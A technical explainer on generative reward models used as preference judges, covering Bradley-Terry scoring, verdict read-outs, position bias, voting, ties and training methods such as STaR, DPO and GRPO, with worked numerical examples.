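# Generative reward models as preference judges and their accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs

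## What is a generative reward model, and what is it for?

A reward model is a program that estimates how much people would like an answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use these estimates to train chatbots and to choose between candidate answers. Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that turns an answer into one number. A generative reward model has no such layer and takes in the question and the candidate answers, then writes its judgement as text, as a chatbot writes a reply. The judgement might be "B is better", a mark out of ten, or a page of reasoning with a verdict at the end. Researchers also call these models "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), or just judges.

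### Learning from comparisons

A program can easily check some qualities of an answer, such as whether a sum is right. Others are harder to check. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Nobody can write down a formula for that, though most readers will have a favourite. Comparing answers is also far easier than writing them, and even people who could never write a good answer can often spot the better of two. So developers collect these comparisons and fit a model to them.

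Preference data is made up of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses, and a label that shows which response someone preferred. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark." The other says that common ocean animals include sharks, whales and dolphins. A labeller who cares about following the instruction will choose the first, but one who likes a fuller answer may choose the second.

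The label is only relative, so the preferred response may also be wrong, just less bad than the other. Labellers often record the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers usually discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred.

A reward model fitted to such pairs has two main uses. The first is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The language model does not change. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a judge from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and used it to choose among the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school maths problems. The share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

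The other use is as a training signal. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring errors do more harm in training than in best-of-N sampling, because they can affect everything the policy writes afterwards rather than a single answer. Developers therefore usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

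A reward model that works well for one use, such as best-of-N sampling, may work less well for another, such as training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark tracked best-of-N results well. For training, they found that the reward model should come from the same base model as the policy, and that results could fall sharply when it did not.

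### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of response 1 winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the rule becomes:

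P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The last expression applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, to the difference in rewards. If response 1 has a reward of 1.2 and response 2 has a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1 and response 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding ten to both rewards leaves that chance unchanged, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

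Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the labeller chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose response 1 and 1.31 if the labeller chose response 2, so a label the model gave a low probability has a larger effect on the model's parameters.

The rule makes assumptions that matter a lot when people disagree. It places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should, more often than not, prefer A to C. Lambert points out that measured preferences need not behave this way. The rule also gives the same 73% whether everybody leans mildly towards response 1 or 73% of people firmly want it and 27% firmly want the other.

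### Scalar, implicit and generative reward models

A scalar reward model applies the formula most directly. The developer takes a language model, adds a layer that maps its internal state at the end of the response to one number, and trains both on preference pairs with the loss above. Many papers call this kind "discriminative"; *RRC* (2026), for instance, sorts mainstream reward models into discriminative and generative.

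Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, add the implicit reward model, a by-product of a training method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. It starts from the usual goal of high reward with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, where a constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives:

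r = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy can learn from the pairs directly.

Any model trained with DPO can therefore also score responses, as long as the reference model is available. Suppose β is 0.1, and response 1 is twenty times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, while response 2 is equally likely under both. The difference in rewards is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which gives response 1 a 57% chance of being preferred.

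These by-products judge preferences with uneven accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used test for reward models, and also tested the same models on older collections of human preferences. A DPO model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 52.8% on the older collections, while two scalar models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored about 75%.

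A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output. The developer writes a prompt containing instructions for judging, the user's question and one or more responses, then reads the verdict from the generated text or from the probabilities the model assigns to verdict words such as "A" and "B". An answer-only judge gives its verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Mahan and colleagues stress that a judge that sees both responses together need not score them separately. It can therefore represent preferences that scores on a single scale cannot, including circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry rules out.

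### From prompted judges to trained ones

The first such judges were general chat models prompted to act as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheaper substitute for human evaluation, which they called "exceptionally slow and costly". They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

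That result made the method popular, though agreement depended on how much the two chatbots differed in quality. It was around 70% when they were close and approached 100% when one was much better.

Researchers began training models specifically as judges almost immediately. Zheng's team tried this with a 13-billion-parameter model, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists several others from 2023, including PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus. Most of these were evaluation tools. In 2024, Zhang's and Mahan's teams trained judges explicitly as reward models and compared them with scalar ones. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers have more recently trained judges with reinforcement learning, much as developers train models to reason.

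### What can differ from the training data

Generative judges are often said to generalize better to unfamiliar data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats this claim in its overview of the field. Whether it is true depends on which data count as unfamiliar.

Test data is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when it comes from a different one. Mahan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 preference pairs about general instructions, and tested them on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (in-distribution) and on RewardBench (out-of-distribution). Switching from one test to the other changes several things at once, and it helps to consider them separately.

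The prompts can change, as when the task stays the same but the questions get harder. Zhang and colleagues trained judges to check word puzzles with lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five and six. They also trained judges on grade-school maths and tested them on competition problems.

The responses can change even when the prompts stay the same. This is nearly unavoidable in policy training, because the policy's writing changes as it learns, and by the end its answers may be quite unlike any that the labellers compared. Zhong and colleagues name weak out-of-distribution generalisation as a main reason reward models are fragile in training. Lambert recommends collecting preference pairs from the current family of models, since each family has its own writing habits.

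The people whose preferences are being judged can also change. The prompt and both responses may be identical to a training example, but the correct label flips because the answer is for somebody else. For example, a teacher setting a quiz wants exactly two sea creatures, while a curious reader might be glad of a third. Unless the prompt describes the person, the judge's input contains nothing to distinguish them.

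The term "out-of-distribution" is hard to apply to a general chat model that has had no training as a judge, because such models learn from enormous and mostly unpublished collections of text, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a test prompt is new to them. Malik and colleagues dealt with this by taking about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots.

### Reading an accuracy score

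Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which the judge picks the labelled winner. Guessing gives 50%, so scores in the fifties are poor. Mahan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, reached 52.25% on UltraFeedback when it had to name a winner immediately, without any training as a judge.

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge ranks the right response above all N − 1 others. Random guessing would be right 1 time in N. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one right response among four, so guessing scores 25% and a score of 54% is respectable.

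The two measures are easy to confuse. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that a judge built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 82.25% on the two-way RewardBench and 54.44% on the four-way RewardBench 2. The judge used rubrics (written lists of criteria) supplied by another model. Much of the drop is expected because the correct response must beat three alternatives instead of one. If it had an independent 82% chance of beating each, it would beat all three only about 55% of the time. The benchmarks also use different questions, so the close match with 54.44% is partly luck.

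The highest attainable accuracy also varies between datasets. Lambert and colleagues note that it is between 60% and 70% on several older preference sets, because the labellers disagreed with one another. A score of 65% may be close to the best possible on one of those sets, but it would be bad on pairs where one response contains a verified error.

### Small judges and what they cost

In this report, a small instruction-tuned model is a general chat model of about 1 to 14 billion parameters that was trained to follow instructions but not specifically to act as a judge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a typical example.

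Developers use generative reward models because they are cheaper than human labelers. Lambert estimates that one preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a large commercial model. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts needs 800,000 scores, which would cost at least $800,000 from humans and less than $8,000 from the model. A small model is cheaper still. One with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a single graphics processor and the developer can run it without paying an outside provider.

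A scalar model saves even more compute over a generative judge of the same size if the judge has to reason. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, contrasts the speed of a scalar model with the "significantly greater computational overhead" of models that write a critique first.

A small model can be a good judge. The top entry in the rankings Malik and colleagues published in 2025 was a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 84.1%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. But the scalar model's developers had trained it on preference pairs for this job, and a small chat model given only a judging prompt has had no such training.

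## How does the model turn two answers into a verdict?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its judgement is generated from these probabilities, whether it takes the form of a letter, a score out of ten or a page of argument. To get a verdict on two answers, a developer must prompt the model for a judgement in a known format and choose a rule for extracting the verdict from the output. Different rules can give quite different accuracies for the same model.

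### The judging prompt

Mahan and colleagues used typical prompts, which they adapted from those Zheng's team wrote in 2023. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to favour a response for its position, its length or the name of the assistant. The user's question and the two responses, labelled A and B, follow these instructions.

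A reasoning judge is prompted to write a short explanation and then a letter in double square brackets, so that a program can find the verdict at the end of a long text. For an answer-only judge, Mahan and colleagues removed the brackets and the request for an explanation from the prompt, so the letter is the first thing the model writes. They also removed the option of declaring a tie.

Models don't always follow the required format. In the experiments of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), locally run models often left out the braces that one verdict format required, so the researchers stopped asking those models for braces. Formatting failures can look like bad judgement when unreadable verdicts count as errors. If 5% of a judge's verdicts are unreadable and 60% of the rest are right, its score is 57%.

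### The probability of a verdict word

The simplest method uses the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. Suppose the model gives "A" 0.56 and "B" 0.24, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens such as "Both" and "The". Ignoring the other tokens and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70.

A program that needs only a winner can stop there and pick A. Policy training needs a reward, and Mahan and colleagues get one by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards. If p is the probability that A is better, then:

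r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of A winning. It is 0 when p is 0.5, 0.85 when p is 0.70, and 2.2 when p is 0.90. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and then turns these scores into probabilities. The log-odds here are the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", so an answer-only judge gives a reward difference much as a scalar model does. But both logits depend on both responses, so the differences need not add up across pairs, which makes circular preferences possible.

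Policy training usually has only one new response to reward, so Mahan and colleagues' formula compares it with a fixed reference response to the same prompt, such as one written by a person or by the policy before training. The reward is the log-odds that the new response beats the reference.

### Swapping the order

The verdict can depend on which response comes first. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. A wins in the first order and B wins in the second. Averaging the two probabilities gives A 0.55, so A wins narrowly, with a reward difference of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Using only the order with A first would give a reward difference of 0.85.

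The log-odds, 0.85 with A first and −0.41 with A second, also indicate how much position matters here. If coming first adds a fixed bonus to a response's log-odds, the underlying preference for A is the midpoint, 0.22, and the bonus is half the gap, 0.63. Position then has almost three times as much influence as the difference between the responses.

Small models can often change their verdict when the order of the two answers is swapped. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs right and wrong answers to questions in maths, science, coding and other subjects. The model's accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, at 54.7% and 54.1%, but its verdict flipped on 44.1% of pairs, and it was right in both orders on only 30.2%. A judge that tossed a coin each time would flip on 50% of pairs and be right both times on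 25%.

The totals didn't show the flips because swapping the order of the answers lost points on some pairs and gained them back on others. The gains and losses don't always cancel out. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs, the same model scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, so a researcher who ran only one order might have judged the model decent or useless depending on which order they used.

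Some benchmarks count a pair as correct only when the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. By that measure, Llama scored 32.3% on JudgeBench, which is poor but above chance.

### Reasoning before the verdict

A reasoning judge's verdict depends on the argument it writes as well as on the responses. Mahan and colleagues print two judges' reasoning about the request for two ocean animals. An untrained judge worked through the six qualities listed in the prompt, repeatedly noted that the three-animal answer was more detailed, and chose it. A judge they had trained also wrote that the two-animal answer lacked detail, but then noted that the user had asked for two species and chose that answer.

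The prompt may have biased the untrained judge towards the longer answer, because it lists "depth" and "level of detail" separately and a longer answer can score on both.

Reasoning can still help a small model a lot. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 52.25% on UltraFeedback when it answered immediately, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and took the majority verdict of 32 attempts.

A verdict's probability is harder to interpret when the judge reasons first. The trained judge wrote that Assistant A's response was more suitable just before it gave its letter. By then the letter was nearly determined, so a probability of 0.99 may mean only that the verdict matches the argument. Another attempt might have argued for B and given B a probability of 0.99. To find out how uncertain the judge is, a developer has to sample several arguments and average the results.

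### Voting

The usual way to combine samples is a majority vote. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when at least three are right, which has probability:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Voting raises accuracy when the judge is right more often than not and lowers it when the judge is wrong more often than not. With p = 0.6, accuracy rises eight points to 68%, and with p = 0.4 it falls eight points to 32%.

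Real gains are smaller than this formula suggests. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that scored 59.8% on the whole PPE benchmark, which adds human preferences to the correctness questions. With 32 votes it scored 61.3%. Independent votes that were each right 59.8% of the time on every pair would have reached about 87%. Mahan and colleagues measured gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points from 32 votes.

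The votes are not independent because they all come from the same model given the same prompt. If the model has a fact wrong or tends to favour long answers, that will affect most of its votes. Random sampling changes the wording of the argument and sometimes its conclusion, but not the model's knowledge or biases.

Voting reduces the randomness of a single sample but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently, so it can lower accuracy even for a judge that is right more than half the time. For example, a judge whose samples are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half has an average accuracy of 60%. With five votes, it gets 99% of the first half right but only 16% of the second, for an average of 58%. With more votes, its accuracy would approach 50%, the share of pairs on which most of its samples are right.

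The order of the answers is one influence that affects all the votes, and a developer can easily cancel it by collecting half the votes in each order. The share of votes can also replace p in the reward formula. If 24 of 32 votes go to A, the reward difference is log(24 / 8), or 1.1. A unanimous vote would give an infinite difference, so the developer has to set a cap.

### Scoring one response at a time

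A pointwise judge reads the question and a single response, then scores the response. Whitehouse and colleagues prompt the judge to describe an ideal answer, compare the response with it, and give a score from 0 to 10 with up to one decimal place. A program then compares the scores of the two responses. Since the judge never sees the two responses together, their order can't affect the result.

A judge that scores each response separately can't compare them directly. A compromise is to show the judge both responses and ask for a score for each, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* does with whole numbers from 1 to 9. Whitehouse and colleagues trained otherwise similar pairwise judges to output a letter naming the better response, two scores, or both. Their judges' accuracies on PPE Correctness were 59.2%, 59.7% and 59.3% respectively, so the output format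 made little difference. They also found that the two scores were further apart when a judge scored the responses together than when a judge scored them separately.

Marks also need rescaling before they can serve as Bradley-Terry rewards. Used directly, a lead of 8 to 7 would mean a 73% chance of winning, but nothing in the prompt makes one mark worth exactly that much. A developer who wants probabilities has to check how often responses with a one-mark lead win, then rescale the marks to match.

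### Ties

Marks often come out equal, and a benchmark then has to decide what a tie is worth. If a share t of pairs tie, ties count as errors, and the judge is right on a share a of the remaining pairs, its accuracy is:

(1 − t) × a

If ties count as wrong, a judge that ties on 35% of pairs and is right on 67% of the rest scores 0.65 × 0.67, or about 44%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. At the same accuracy on untied pairs, any tie rate above about 25% puts the score below 50%. Breaking the ties at random would add half of the 35%, raising the score to about 61%.

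Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows the same effect. As a pointwise judge on PPE Correctness, it tied on 25.1% of pairs and chose correctly on 42.9%. Its accuracy was therefore 57% on the untied pairs, or 55.5% on all pairs if each tie counts as half a point.

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judges do better than pairwise ones under a strict measure, which counts both ties and flipped verdicts as errors. On this measure, untrained Llama scores 42.9% pointwise and 30.2% pairwise, and the judges they trained at the same size score 53.8% and 39.1%. But if a tie deserves half a point, flips should be treated the same way, by averaging accuracy over the two orders. Untrained Llama then scores 55.5% pointwise and 54.4% pairwise, and the trained judges score 58.5% and 58.8%. Most of the pointwise advantage came from ties being rarer than flips, and neither format was much better than the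 other at telling good answers from bad.

Ties are common because judges use only a few of the available ratings. Malik and colleagues tested generative models on RewardBench 2 by asking them to rate each of four candidate responses separately from 1 to 10. They found that the judges "typically lack granularity" and tended to give several candidates the same rating. A judge received half a point if the right response tied for first with one other, a third of a point if it tied with two, and a quarter if all four tied. A judge that rates every response 8 therefore gets 25%, the same as guessing.

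A finer scale may not reduce ties much. Whitehouse and colleagues' prompt allowed 101 different scores, but Llama still gave both answers the same score on a quarter of pairs. By comparison, a judge that picked 7, 8 or 9 at random with equal probability would tie on a third.

Averaging several samples works better, because two averages are much less likely to match exactly. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored 57.8% on PPE with one score per response and 70.0% with the average of 32. On the correctness half, its accuracy rose from 65.0%, with 13.7% ties, to 74.8%. Its accuracy on untied pairs had already been about 75%, so the gain is roughly what we would expect if averaging mainly broke the ties. An answer-only judge can produce an average with less compute by weighting each possible mark by its probability. If it gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8"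 a probability of 0.4, the score is 7.4.

A judge is sometimes correct to give two answers equal marks. One part of RewardBench 2 has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red and green are equally good answers. On these questions, Malik and colleagues give a model credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gaps among right answers smaller than the gap between right and wrong.

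### The probability of "yes"

Zhang and colleagues use judges they call generative verifiers. Each judge is given a problem and one proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes". Like a mark, it rates one response at a time, but it can take any value between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rare.

The reasoning version first writes a check of the solution, starting from the instruction "Let's verify step by step." It then answers the same question. The final score is the average probability of "Yes" over 32 such checks.

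In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. He pays $10 for one service, and two others cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution was wrong because it applied the $10 price to the pair rather than to each service, which gave a discounted total of $8 instead of $16 and overstated his savings. A conventional scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier calculated $16 for the pair, identified the mistake, and gave an average score of 0.0015.

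The checks do not always agree so clearly. On a harder algebra problem, where the solution contained an arithmetic slip, the checks averaged 0.438, while the scalar verifier gave 0.827. An average of 0.438 is low enough to reject the solution if the threshold is 0.5. Best-of-N sampling has no threshold, so the solution would still win if every other candidate scored lower.

Two of these scores can also be turned into a preference. Suppose one solution gets 0.9 and another 0.6, and exactly one of them is correct. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that it is the first is:

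(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.86

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result if each response's reward is the log-odds of "Yes". For policy training, a developer can also use the probability of "Yes" itself as the reward. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) does this with a judge that is given a reference answer. A response with a probability just above one half then gets a lower reward than one with a probability near 1.

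The method suits questions that have a correct answer. For the two goldfish poems, "Is the answer correct?" has no clear meaning. Even in maths, two correct solutions should both score close to 1, and the small difference between their scores is weak evidence of which one a student would find easier to follow.

### Ranking several responses

Best-of-N sampling and policy training usually involve more than two responses. A listwise judge takes them all at once and picks the best or ranks them. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested generative judges both this way, asking which of four responses was best, and by having them rate each response separately. They reported whichever method worked better for each model, which slightly favours the generative judges because each had two chances.

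Listwise judging needs only one call to the model, but naming a winner leaves the other responses unranked, and even a full ranking does not show how much better one response is than another. Order effects are also harder to cancel, because four responses can appear in 24 orders.

The table compares the cost of ranking eight responses with each read-out, without voting.

| Read-out | What the judge sees | What it produces | Calls for eight responses |
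|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a verdict word | Two responses | Probability that A is better | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Reasoning, then a verdict | Two responses | An argument and a letter | 28, or 56 in both orders |
| Pointwise score | One response | A mark, such as 7.5 | 8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | One response | Probability of being correct | 8 |
| Listwise ranking | All eight responses | The best one, or an order | 1 |

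The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges generated around 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict, and their pointwise judge generated 300 to 400. At those rates, judging all 28 pairs of eight responses in both orders takes about 28,000 tokens, while scoring each response separately takes about 2,800.

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a main reason why pairwise judges are awkward for policy training. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. With a pairwise judge, the developer often has to compare every pair and then convert the wins and losses into scores with a rating system such as Elo. Comparing each response with one fixed reference, as in Mahan and colleagues' formula, would bring the number of calls back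 to eight, or sixteen if each pair is judged in both orders.

### Judges that write their own criteria

Apart from listing some general qualities, all these prompts leave the judge to decide what makes an answer good. Some judges write down their criteria first. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from 2025, writes principles suited to each case, uses them to criticise the responses, and then gives scores. The criteria can therefore change with the task, for example between a poem and a proof.

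Different samples can produce different principles, which may make their votes less alike. DeepSeek-GRM can use a second model, a meta reward model, to guide the voting. Whitehouse and colleagues list its PPE scores as 62.2% with one sample and 65.2% with 32 samples and the meta reward model.

But a pointwise judge that writes new criteria for every response might mark one answer mainly on accuracy and its rival mainly on style, so the two marks would not be comparable. Hu and colleagues tested this with three versions of a pointwise judge using Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba. The first analysed and scored each response without writing criteria. The second wrote criteria from the question and the response. The third wrote criteria from the question alone, then used them for every response.

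| Benchmark | Responses per question | No written criteria | Criteria for each response | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Shared criteria did better on all three benchmarks. Hu and colleagues point out that the advantage grows with the number of responses, which makes sense if the benefit comes from judging them all by the same standard. But the benchmarks also differ in their questions and difficulty, and RewardBench, at 90%, left less room for improvement. A cleaner test would vary the number of responses to the same questions.

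Hu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to work this way. It gives a sub-score for each criterion before the overall mark, and can adjust the overall mark for something the criteria missed, since criteria written from the question alone can't anticipate everything in a response. Its marks run from 0 to 10 in half points. The researchers had tried finer steps such as 0.1, but the scores often didn't match the evidence in the judge's own analysis. Averaging four evaluations per response, instead of using one, also raised the judge's mean accuracy over five benchmarks from 77.4% to 80.2%.

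## How is a language model trained to judge?

A preference pair has a label but usually no explanation of why one response is better. The label is enough to train an answer-only judge, which only has to output a label. A reasoning judge has to write an argument first, and the label doesn't specify what that argument should contain. Most training methods for reasoning judges are different ways to work around the missing explanation.

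### Training on the verdict alone

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The developer gives the model a judging prompt with both responses and trains it to output the labelled letter. The loss for each pair is:

loss = −log(probability of the correct letter)

If an answer-only judge gives "A" a probability of 0.70 and "B" 0.30, the loss is 0.36 when the label is A and 1.20 when it is B. The judge learns from much the same loss as a scalar model. When all the probability is on these two letters, it is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B" in place of the difference in rewards.

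Mahan and colleagues used this training to raise Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs from 52.25% to between 73% and 74%, about level with a scalar model trained on the same data. Developers often include each pair in both orders so that the judge can't do well by favouring one position. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) turned 21,000 pairs of stories into 42,000 training examples this way in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*.

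### Keeping the arguments that worked

For a reasoning judge, one source of arguments is the judge itself. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a method from 2022, has the model write an argument and a verdict for each pair, discards those with the wrong verdict, and trains the model on the rest. The developer can then repeat the process with the updated model. The loss covers the argument as well as the letter:

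loss = −log(probability of the argument) − log(probability of the correct letter, given the argument)

Mahan and colleagues found that this training did not improve Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 32 votes, the model scored 67.75% on UltraFeedback before training and 67.4% after.

One likely reason is that the filter lets lucky guesses through. Suppose a judge can tell which response is better on 35% of pairs and guesses on the other 65%. It will be right 67.5% of the time, and almost half of the arguments that pass the filter will come from guesses. The filter also removes every example from the pairs the judge always gets wrong, the ones it most needs to learn from.

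Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*. A correct judgement of one pair might be "answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better", and a correct judgement of another might be the same sentence with the numbers swapped. A model trained to copy both can learn the sentence without learning to tell which answer has the errors.

### Arguments written from the known answer

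A developer can get arguments for the difficult pairs by giving a model the label and asking it for a justification, which Mahan and colleagues call post-rationalization. The judge then trains on the argument and the letter with the same loss as in STaR, but without the label in its prompt. On UltraFeedback this worked much better than STaR, with accuracy close to 74%, though the resulting judge did less well on unfamiliar data.

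The arguments can also come from a stronger model, a method researchers usually call distillation. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 8,700 labelled pairs and asked for a structured argument for each label. In every argument, the judge first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or a chat. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the responses, and for chats, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion.

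Chen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same set of about 9,000 pairs, once with these arguments and once with only letter labels. The judge trained on arguments averaged 79.2% over three benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for the judge trained on labels.

Training a judge on a stronger model's arguments can make it less accurate. When Mahan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter judge on arguments from GPT-4, its accuracy on UltraFeedback fell to 62.85%, below that of the untrained model. Two further rounds of training on the judge's own successful arguments raised it to 71.73%. They attribute the initial drop to GPT-4's arguments being too unlike anything the small model would write itself.

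A model that is given the label before it writes its reasoning can produce a fluent argument for it even when the label is wrong. The argument may also leave out steps that someone without the label would need to work out the answer.

### Using the wrong verdicts too

STaR throws away the arguments that led to wrong verdicts. DPO, usually applied to chatbots, can make use of them. The prompt is now the whole judging task, the preferred "response" is an argument with the right verdict, and the rejected one is an argument with the wrong verdict. The loss is:

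loss = −log σ(β × log(π(right) / π₀(right)) − β × log(π(wrong) / π₀(wrong)))

Here σ is the logistic function, π is the probability under the judge in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two. At the start of training π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63 if the right argument becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely.

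The DPO loss depends on the contrast between right and wrong arguments, so phrases that are equally common in both contribute little. This deals with the problem Ye and colleagues describe. The gains over STaR were large. Mahan and colleagues' DPO judge scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback, compared with 67.4% for the STaR judge. On UltraInteract, a set of maths, coding and logic problems, DPO raised the same base model from 68.8% to 90.2%, though scalar and answer-only judges reached about 94%.

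DPO needs both a right and a wrong judgement for each pair, but a model may give the same verdict every time. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgements per pair and matched right ones with wrong ones to form up to four contrasts. They also prompted the model with a hint naming the better answer, and again with one naming the worse answer, so that any pair could have a contrast. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on commercial preference data from three fields. It scored 72.4% on creative writing, 85.0% on maths and 70.1% on code. A scalar model with the same base and data scored 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4%, so only the difference on creative writing was large enough to matter.

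### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

In DPO, the developer usually collects the arguments before training starts, so they become outdated as the judge changes. Reinforcement learning samples new arguments from the current judge at every step and rewards those that end in the right verdict, so nobody has to supply any. Several teams published judges trained this way in 2025, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another, the Reward Reasoning Model.

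Whitehouse and colleagues gave their judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. They built the training pairs without human labels. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, which produced a plausible but worse response to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, the bad response reached the wrong result. They trained their pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scored the two responses separately, and both scores were rewarded if the better response scored higher.

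Most of these teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a judge writes eight arguments about one preference pair, and six end in the right verdict. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each right verdict has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each wrong verdict has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73.

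GRPO then makes every token in the six correct outputs more likely and every token in the two incorrect ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and a further penalty usually keeps the judge close to the original model.

Rarer outcomes have larger advantages. If only one of the eight verdicts were right, its advantage would be +2.65, and each wrong verdict would get −0.38. If all eight were right or all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the judge would learn nothing from that pair.

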